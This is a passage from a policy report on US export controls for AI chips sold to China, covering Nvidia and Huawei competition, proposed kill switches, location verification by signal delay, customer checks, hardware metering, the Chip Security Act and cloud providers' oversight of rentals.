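Losing access to the next generation of chips would matter most to developers of the largest models, because their foreign competitors would get more computing for their money. But the United States already bars China from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Nvidia has begun shipping their successor, Vera Rubin, to American cloud companies. Nvidia can't gain leverage by threatening to withhold these chips unless it first has permission to sell them to China.

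| What the buyer loses | When the loss starts to hurt | Effect on a training run under way |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | After a year or two, apart from security fixes | None |
| Official repairs | Within months on a large cluster, perhaps not for years on one server | Small, if the owner has spare servers |
| Replacement chips | Gradually, over several years | Small, for the same reason |
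| The next generation | When competitors start using it | None |

DeepSeek's case is a partial test of whether ending chip sales gives the supplier leverage. Nvidia sold the H800 in China for nearly seven months before the United States blocked sales in October 2023. DeepSeek released its V3 model more than a year later, in December 2024, and IFP noted that the company had trained V3 and its successor R1 largely on Nvidia chips, mostly H800s and H20s. The end of H800 sales did not stop DeepSeek from using the H800s it already had. The test is partial because Chinese companies could still buy the H20 at the time.

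### What remote disabling would take

A chip that its maker could switch off would give the supplier much faster leverage. Nvidia would probably have to build this feature into the firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip, before the sale.

A manufacturer could design a chip that shuts down when it receives a command with the manufacturer's digital signature, but the owner could block the command by keeping the server off the internet. Another design would run for a fixed period and then stop unless the owner entered a new signed code. Disconnecting the server would not prevent this shutdown, and a technician could still carry the code to an isolated server on a memory stick.

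Expiry codes would still leave a lot of time for military training. If each code lasted 90 days, a server of eight H200s could adapt a 70-billion-weight model 60 times before the code ran out. To refuse the next code, the manufacturer would have to know that the server was in the wrong hands or that its owner was misusing it, which exporters have great trouble finding out. The owner could also use its physical access to the chip to look for ways around the check. Expiry codes would not affect chips already sold unless their owners agreed to install new firmware.

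In an Nvidia blog post in August 2025, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. Reber argued that hackers and hostile governments would try to take over any such control. His example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government was to hold the keys, and researchers found flaws in the design. Reber also rejected the comparison with phones that can be wiped remotely, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

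Reber's security argument is strong against a single key that could disable every Nvidia chip, since hospitals and banks use the same hardware as AI laboratories, but weaker against an expiry code that the buyer knows about, with a separate key for each chip. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because customers would pay less for a chip that its maker could turn off. Nvidia has ruled out the only form of leverage that might interrupt a training run.

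### The H20 dispute and Beijing's limits on American chips

Five days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia makes this chip for China, and the United States had just agreed to let it resume sales. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It told the company to hand over documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence that they did.

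The regulator may have had mixed motives, because doubts about American chips help Chinese chipmakers. Over the next few weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

Beijing has since managed purchases of American chips more systematically. Tang and Tran described reports that it required companies to buy Chinese and foreign chips in a "70:30" ratio. According to Bresnick, it told data-centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Beijing was preparing to let leading AI companies buy some H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000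 in total, if they explained how many they wanted and why. The H200s were for training, and officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought that Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily without giving up on self-sufficiency.

A threat to cut off a dependent buyer works only if the buyer believes it, but a buyer who believes it has good reason to find another supplier. In the H20 dispute, an unproven allegation of a kill switch was enough for Chinese officials to justify buying less.

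### The case for selling

American officials and Nvidia executives have made three main arguments for selling chips to China. One is that Chinese developers will stay on American technology. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them.

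The mechanism Lutnick crudely described is real. Developers who have written years of code for CUDA must rewrite and retest parts of it before they can use Huawei's chips. Switching takes more work the longer they stay with Nvidia.

A second argument is that refusing to sell speeds up the development of Chinese chips. If Nvidia can't sell in China, its customers there have to buy from Huawei, which gets their money and learns from the faults they report. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

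Huang has also argued that China's military will not depend on American chips. He told CNN in July 2025 that the military "simply can't rely on" them because the United States could limit the supply at any time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a more cautious case when it opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). This justifies allowing sales of older chips as newer ones appear, without assuming that the buyer will become dependent.

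### The case against

Critics reply that the buyer gains the computing power as soon as it installs the chips, while any influence over the buyer comes later, if at all. According to Tang and Tran, the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that selling all 890,000 chips allowed under the American cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected level for 2026. It added that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as the American company xAI's data centre, Colossus 2, had in March.

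They also expect China to develop its own chips whatever the United States does. Bresnick wrote that Beijing identified its reliance on foreign chips as a weakness more than ten years ago and knows that Washington could restrict supplies again at any time. A pause in the restrictions, he argued, would therefore not persuade it to stop subsidising Chinese chips. He sees China as using American chips to stay competitive now while investing in its own for later. Tang and Tran similarly saw the H200 as a "temporary bridge" and warned that every extra monitoring condition gives Beijing another reason to want its own chips.

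Withholding chips would achieve little if they were plentiful. IFP quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This supports the critics because it suggests that the restrictions hurt DeepSeek. It also partly supports Lutnick, since a company hurt by losing access to American chips depends on them.

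Huang's argument about the military is the weakest of the three. An army that wants to train a model needs the chips to work for only days or weeks, and it keeps the weights even if every chip then fails. Procurement records show military units asking for Nvidia chips after the ban. Bresnick also noted that the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that China's armed forces were "aggressively" seeking American chips. The argument also fits poorly with Nvidia's promise not to build kill switches. The United States can stop future deliveries, but by Nvidia's account nobody can remotely stop the chips the military already has. Huang's point applies better to weapons that each need an onboard computer, because an army at war has to keep replacing them.

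### Huawei's chips in 2026

If Chinese chips were already as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's, the United States would have little leverage and little reason to refuse sales. The leading Chinese series is Huawei's Ascend. Tang and Tran wrote in February that Nvidia's H200 was generally thought to have more mature software, better networking between chips and more performance per watt, though the gap narrows when developers tune their systems carefully for Chinese hardware.

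Huawei is improving its chips quickly. Its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists 288 gigabytes of memory and a memory speed of 9,600 gigabytes a second, both about twice the H200's. However, these are planned specifications for a chip that is not yet on sale, and Nvidia is now two generations past the H200.

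Production is a bigger problem than design. According to Bresnick, Huawei is expected to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, which would provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. The company admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor. In early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of the 960DT to supply their own, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei's researchers will describe a custom design for such memory at a conference in February, but the company would still have to mass-produce it. IFP warned in 2025 that Huawei's production relied on a stockpile of foreign memory and on more than two million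 chip parts bought from TSMC through shell companies. It estimated that these would be enough for about a million of the chips Huawei was then making. A buyer that must find scarce memory before using a Chinese chip still depends on suppliers, although the memory may come from a company that the United States doesn't control.

Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. Even if Xu is right, the comparison is weak evidence of what buyers prefer, because the US and Chinese governments have both restricted Nvidia's sales, and official figures leave out smuggled chips.

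### What Chinese companies bought

Prices and orders are better evidence of what Chinese companies want. The price of an H200 server tripled in a year, which would not have happened if buyers regarded Huawei's chips as a full substitute. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with American limits, according to AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong chips. Their combined list price is more than $35 billion, or about $12,000 each. Beijing could still block the deliveries, but the orders fit Lutnick's claim that Chinese companies want to stay with Nvidia.

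The companies need Beijing's approval, however, to bring the chips into the mainland. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, waiting for that approval.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with other records. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October. According to EconoTimes, the published American approvals include at least 300,000 chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, which leaves fewer than 600,000 for Nvidia. Nvidia may not have counted all the chips in Hong Kong as sold, later licences may cover some of them, or Reuters' sources may have overestimated the number.

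Nvidia has since stopped these shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The licensed sales had made up only 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) reported that the company forecast even higher total revenue for the next quarter while assuming no data-centre computing sales to China. Nvidia can evidently grow without the Chinese market while demand elsewhere is this strong.

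These figures don't fully support either side. The United States approved large H200 sales, and Huawei still brought its next training chip forward, so approval alone did not slow the development of Chinese chips. But so few H200s entered the mainland that nobody knows how Huawei would have fared against unrestricted competition. The sudden jump in Chinese computing power that critics forecast has not happened either. If 890,000 chips would raise China's total by 250 per cent, the 80,000 to 96,000 chips that correspond to Nvidia's reported sales would raise it by about a quarter. The true increase is probably smaller still, because the forecast seems to understate China's existing computing power if smugglers have brought in as many chips as SemiAnalysis estimates.

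Both forecasts assumed that China would take the chips it was offered. Beijing has instead let in enough to ease shortages and kept the rest out to protect Chinese suppliers. It therefore has more control than Washington over how dependent Chinese companies become, as Tang and Tran expected. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong exist and Beijing releases them, the critics' forecast could come true quickly, with an increase of about 170 per cent by the same calculation.

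### Chinese chips and the loss of oversight

The best remaining argument for selling is that it gives the United States information about who will use the chips. An American exporter that sells H200s under the January 2026 rule has to name the buyer, check it for military ties and list its intended remote users. When a Chinese military university buys Huawei chips, no American company has to ask who will use them, and no American official can request an end-use check. Nvidia can at least refuse a suspicious order, whereas Huawei has no reason to refuse one from China's armed forces.

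But selling American chips gives officials only limited oversight of military training. They learn mostly about the declared buyer, and a civilian company can buy H200s openly while the military trains its own models on Huawei chips. The sale then adds to China's total computing power, yet officials learn nothing about the military's share. The information would be worth the extra computing power only if the exporter could see how buyers use the chips after delivery, and the January rule does not provide a way to do that.

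The loss of oversight could spread beyond China. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips anywhere could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. BIS could penalise a Malaysian company for using these chips, but it would have no American supplier to ask about them. For now, Huawei's shortages at home limit those sales more than the warning does.

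## Ways to check where exported chips are and what they do

An exported chip's location is easier to check than who controls it, and far easier to check than what it computes. But location is the least useful of the three for detecting military training, because a chip can train a military model without leaving the building named on its licence.

Avellar and Grunewald surveyed ten checks that BIS, exporters or private auditors could carry out within about a year. They rated each for effectiveness and how much it intrudes on the chip's owner.

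| Question | Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Tracing shipping documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Where is it? | On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Where is it? | Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Where is it? | Video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
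| Where is it? | Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Where is it? | Location verification by signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Who has it? | Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Who has it? | Audits of KYC checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| What does it compute? | Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
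| What does it compute? | Audits of the computing that cloud companies supply | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

A check rated high would be hard to evade for well-funded buyers with state links, companies that buy through fronts, and brokers who exist only to smuggle. A sophisticated buyer could evade a check rated medium, and even a moderately well-funded buyer could evade one rated low. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement and are not based on tests.

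Six of the checks in the table concern where chips are, and two concern how they are used. One of those two, auditing cloud companies, doesn't apply to a buyer that runs its own chips. Officials could only compare that buyer's declared purpose with its known business, which is one of the two weakest checks in the table.

### How signal delay shows where a chip is

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works in five steps:

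1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature.
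5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. The random number is new each time, so the owner cannot reuse an old reply.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, two thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance:

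greatest distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. That circle includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even over a radio link, where signals travel at almost the speed of light, the chip could be at most 750 kilometres away.

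The result is an upper limit on the distance, and the true distance is usually much shorter because cables take detours and both the routers and the chip's own signing take time. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres to the estimate. A reply after 25 milliseconds could come from southern China or from a badly connected data centre in Malaysia, just across the strait from Singapore. A fast reply can therefore rule out that a chip is in China, but a slow one only gives officials a reason to look further.

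Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner with fast private links could make a chip seem closer than it is. This could defeat a test based on typical internet delays, but not one that strictly applies the speed-of-light limit. A strict test, however, needs landmarks near the chips. Hanoi, for example, is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply took less than about 1.3 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely.

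The method is cheap. Estimates are less than $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The higher yearly figure is about a tenth of BIS's enforcement budget for 2026, but chipmakers would probably run the network, and the expense would be very small for Nvidia.

A rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.

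### When a chip does not reply

A chip can respond to a location check only when it has power and a network connection, so location verification cannot track it through ports and warehouses. In the Super Micro case, servers allegedly went to China without running in the country where the buyer was supposed to use them. Location verification would not have flagged them in Shenzhen. It would have shown only that servers expected to come online in Southeast Asia had not responded.

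When a chip doesn't respond to a remote check, it is hard to tell why. Its owner may have put it in storage, sent it for repair or kept it off the internet for security, as a bank might. If Nvidia's account is right, tens of thousands of Megaspeed's chips were in warehouses in late 2025 and could not have responded. Officials who treated every unresponsive chip as smuggled would accuse many honest owners, but if they ignored unresponsive chips, a military laboratory could avoid detection by disconnecting its chips from the internet.

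Avellar and Grunewald's high rating makes sense only if someone investigates the chips that don't respond. They suggest checking signal delay continuously as a first step, using video to look into anomalies, and visiting sites only in the most suspicious cases. The small number of BIS officers abroad would then matter less, because the software would clear most chips and leave fewer to investigate.

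The landmarks are another weak point, because anyone who takes control of one can falsify its timings. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, since anyone with a copy can respond in the chip's place from another location. Neither attack is easy, but a government that wanted the chips badly enough could attempt both.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and that data-centre owners install it to see all their chips in one place, watch for faults and confirm cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. The tool uses server data as well as signal delay to judge location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

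Installing the tool was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install it. These companies can use the tool's records to show BIS which chips they have and where the chips are. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

The announcement came one day before Jensen Huang was due to appear before Congress, and a week after Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive following a brief resignation. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Bloomberg's reporters called the announcement a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

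Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The requirement should increase coverage, but the announcement mentions only neoclouds, not internet companies that run their own chips. A laboratory that bought a server from a smuggler would also have no reason to install the software.

Nvidia's main way to punish a neocloud that removes the tool is to refuse its next order. This may work on a rental business that needs new chips every year to stay competitive.

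Honest customers seem to mind the tool less than the paperwork around it. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips. But he worried that customers who had already passed proper screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

### Inspectors, cameras and couriers

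Inspection visits are the most intrusive way to locate chips, and one of the most expensive, because someone has to travel to the site and count them. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve visits for high-risk exports. After the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case, they advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs, look for tampered labels, and verify the identity of the staff who show them round. An inspector can also ask a running chip to sign a random number, as in location verification. The chip signs with a secret key, which a smuggler cannot fake the way they could fake a serial number on a sticker.

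Once the owner has installed them, cameras cost less than visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already monitors nuclear material with cameras housed in containers that reveal tampering. In a data centre, the main risk is that the owner replaces the footage with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that digitally sign their footage and placing them within view of one another, so that anyone who tampers with one is filmed by another.

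In a video walkthrough, the owner's staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go. The auditor can ask them to open a particular rack or hold up a code that nobody knew beforehand, so the staff can't substitute a prepared recording. Walkthroughs need no installation, so they suit buildings where fixed cameras are impractical.

In the 1980s, the IAEA's nuclear inspectors concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. A camera in a declared data centre has the same limitation, since it shows the chips there but not what is happening in an undeclared building.

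Random return requests would let BIS inspect chips without visiting the owner's site. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A chip already in another country would be unlikely to arrive in time. Officials would check the chips that arrived, test them for forged identifiers and send them back.

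Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres replace broken chips anyway. Staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of their 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. That is a twentieth of the pessimistic failure rate implied by Meta's training run, so buyers may need replacements even less often.

The burden depends on how small a diversion BIS wants to detect. A data centre with 10,000 chips would normally replace about 45 a year. If 1,000 chips had been diverted, 29 random requests would give a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them. If only 100 had been diverted, BIS would need nearly 300 requests for the same chance, more than six times the normal number of yearly replacements.

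The programme would also need a central register of who owns each chip, secure storage at embassies and staff who can recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places where diversion is likely, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. It would be much harder to run in mainland China, where the government could tell companies not to take part.

Tracing a sample of chips through invoices, transport records and warehouse receipts is less trouble for the owner than any of these methods, but smugglers can forge documents. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing could still confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

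### Who has the chip

Knowing where a chip is helps little in determining who controls it. A server in an approved building in Kuala Lumpur may belong to a local company, to a front for a Chinese one, or to a company that changed owners last month.

Sellers already collect a customer's name, address and financial statements. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the seller also find out who ultimately owns the customer, who its directors are and where it will install the chips. The seller then compares these names with American blacklists, usually through a commercial service that searches company records, such as WireScreen's.

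Services that check who owns a buyer can miss an owner hidden behind a chain of companies that their database hasn't linked. The search then finds nothing, and the seller may feel more confident than it should. The check also happens before the sale, so it can't show what the buyer later does with the chips.

An audit can test whether a chip seller carried out its know-your-customer (KYC) checks. For each large customer, the seller would file a report from an approved auditor or screening service. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would compare these reports with licences and shipping records, and software would flag any large customer without a report. BIS would first have to create a scheme for approving auditors, since none exists.

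Such an audit should catch a careless seller, and a company would find it harder to avoid asking awkward questions if it knew an outsider would read the file. Deception is harder to catch, because an auditor who read only forged documents, like those allegedly used in the Super Micro case, would probably believe them.

A register of chips would help officials trace them after the sale. Each new owner would have to register the chip's serial number, so if officials found a chip that its current owner hadn't registered, they would at least know the last registered owner. But foreign resellers and their governments would have to cooperate, and the register would record owners, who may not be the people using the chips.

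### Why use is the hardest to check

Suppose two laboratories buy identical servers. One trains a model to mark flooded houses in satellite photographs for rescuers, and the other trains a model to mark military lorries. Both might use the same neural network with the same number of weights, and in both cases the chips multiply and add numbers. The difference is in the pictures and their labels, which the chips also receive as numbers.

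A chip's location, electricity consumption and total number of operations could be the same whether it is training a military model or a civilian one. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need to see the training data, the finished model or the contract that funded it. A civilian company has good reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets or patients' records, and China's Data Security Law may forbid it from giving such files to foreign law enforcement.

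The alternative is to judge from outside whether a buyer's declared use fits its business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory that uses an unusual amount of computing. They propose that auditors compare the declaration with company registers and annual reports, but concede that a sophisticated buyer could set up or acquire a front company whose business explains the order. A large internet company would not need a front, since it has a plausible reason to own ten thousand chips.

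Military work can also be a tiny fraction of a data centre's computing. Ten thousand H200s fill 1,250 servers, which provide 112,500 days of server time in 90 days. Adapting a 70-billion-weight model takes a day and a half on one server, or 1/75,000 of that total. A company could accurately report 99.9 per cent of its computing and still have enough left over for 75 such jobs. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses of AI may not need much computing, and they regard checks on use as one layer of enforcement rather than the main safeguard against a determined adversary.

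### Hardware that measures its own work

Some engineers hope the hardware itself can report what it is doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for this and rated how close each is to working. Those ready today reveal the least about what a model is for.

One approach is to train a classifier, a small AI model that detects AI training from a cluster's electricity use, memory use and network traffic. Such classifiers have reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of neural network. That result applies to cloud companies that cooperate, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an owner who tries to disguise the work. They are also of little use here because officials already expect to find AI training in a building full of H200s and need to know whom it is for.

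Electricity meters provide less detailed information. Ansari cites an estimate that training BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or a steady 150 kilowatts. Meters or infrared images can therefore help to find a large undeclared data centre. Power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often this kind of monitoring would produce false alarms. A single server and its cooling might draw 15 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the total in a building with 1,250 servers.

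A more ambitious idea is a meter inside the chip that counts its operations. Ansari compares three designs:

- **Scattered blocks:** Thousands of small circuits across the chip each count down a usage allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors, but each would be physically exposed.
- **A guard processor:** A second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure and might slow the chip down.
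- **Existing counters:** The H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses to help engineers find faults. Using these counters would cost the least, but the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers this design the weakest against a hostile owner.

None of the research Ansari reviewed includes a working prototype of a secure meter. By one estimate, developing one would take 18 months to four years, and getting it into enough chips would take another four. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034, but the H200s already delivered would not have them.

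Even a perfect meter would count a chip's operations without showing what they were for. It could show that a company had trained a very large model, which would matter under a treaty limiting the biggest models. But it could not distinguish the training of a smaller model, such as one that recognises military targets, from the company's other jobs.

Cryptographic proof of training comes closer to showing what the chips are used for. A developer would use it to show that a set of weights came from a declared training run on declared data. Ansari places this among the least mature mechanisms. It also depends on the developer declaring the run, and a company with a secret military customer would leave that run out. Officials could notice the omission only if they also had an accurate meter and the missing run was too large to be mistaken for a measurement error.

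Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves traces, as it does on the seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment. This is more realistic, since the owner has the chip in its own building and can work on it for years. But a broken seal is useful only if an inspector sees it, and visits to Chinese data centres depend on China's Ministry of Commerce.

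### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make some of these checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Secretary would have one year to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country.

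The Act does not prescribe location verification by signal delay, and the Commerce Department would choose the method. The mechanism could consist of inspections, statements by companies or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The strictest option would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online. The law could therefore lead to anything from a worldwide network of landmarks to signed statements from companies.

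Whichever mechanism the department chose, companies would also have to tell BIS when they could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, or when they found signs of tampering. Officials would then have a legal basis for asking about chips that did not respond, after allowing the owner reasonable time for repairs. The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each chip's location and user.

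In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticised these provisions as too slow and too weak. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticisms rest on passages quoted from the bill. The original version allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms, while the committee's version allows a year. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because the department has two years to assess them and another two to require them, and it may decide not to require them at all. The bill also refers to "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced, so an owner who knows the date can move servers in time for the inspection.

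The Act's main limitation for military model training is that it is meant to detect chips that have gone to forbidden countries. It would not flag a licensed H200 that a Chinese internet company used to train a model for the navy.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

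Foster has an interest in the bill, and his account is uncorroborated. But Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds less than three weeks after the interview, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking might be infeasible. The descriptions "new" and "untested" are better supported, since Avellar and Grunewald also call the method novel and the prototype rudimentary. Fleet Intelligence is on more than 100,000 chips, which shows that tracking works when owners want to cooperate. How well it works with unwilling owners is unknown, and only a large trial in which people try to deceive it would show this.

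Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which would be checked before a chip could connect. This would come close to the remote control over chips that Nvidia has ruled out, and would probably meet more resistance than requiring chips to report their location.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly law that sets US defence policy. Lawmakers like to attach other measures to this bill because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills on 3 December.

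The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. It contains the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The Match Act would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, said the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The United States already refuses to license those chips for China, but a statutory ban would take the decision away from the Commerce Department for that period.

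The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December 2026, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld wrote that the House could vote that week.

If the defence bill keeps the March deadlines and becomes law in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms, and possibly until the end of 2030 to require stronger ones. The requirement would apply to chips that are exported, reexported or transferred, so a chip that reached its buyer before the requirement took effect and stayed there would apparently need no tracking.

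## What a cloud provider can see and stop

A cloud company that rents out AI chips keeps them in its own data centre, so it doesn't need signal delays or return requests to find them. It also knows which customer is using which chips, and it can end that customer's access at any time. An exporter loses both abilities on delivery. But the cloud company usually can't see the content of the customer's work, so it can measure a training run closely without knowing that the model is for an army.

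### A rental from sign-up to shutdown

Suppose an engineering firm rents one server with eight H200s for 37 hours to adapt a model with 70 billion weights for a military client. Another company rents 10,000 H200s for 18 days to train a model of the same size from scratch.

At sign-up, the provider asks each customer for a name, a billing address and a means of payment. Every login then adds an internet address, a time and details of the device. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) drew on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers, and found that they already collected this information. It also warned that customers can fake much of it, so a front company could pass these checks, as it could when buying chips. The provider has more chances to notice, however, because an exporter usually checks a buyer once, while a provider receives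 new login records throughout the rental.

The size of the order is much harder to fake, since the provider assigns the chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the engineering firm's roughly 300 chip-hours would cost $600, and the larger customer's 4.3 million would cost about $8.6 million. For large customers, Heim and colleagues suggested checks like those that banks make on risky clients. These can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners, which no provider would do for a $600 order.

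Next, customers upload their data. Providers measure how much data enters and leaves, and some charge for it. They do not normally open the files, which could hold medical records or intercepted messages.

While the chips run, the provider monitors their electricity use and the traffic between servers, mainly to find faults and plan capacity. Some providers also record how busy each chip's arithmetic units and memory are. A large training run would stand out because thousands of chips would work at a steady rate for weeks, exchanging data in a regular pattern and sending little to the outside world.

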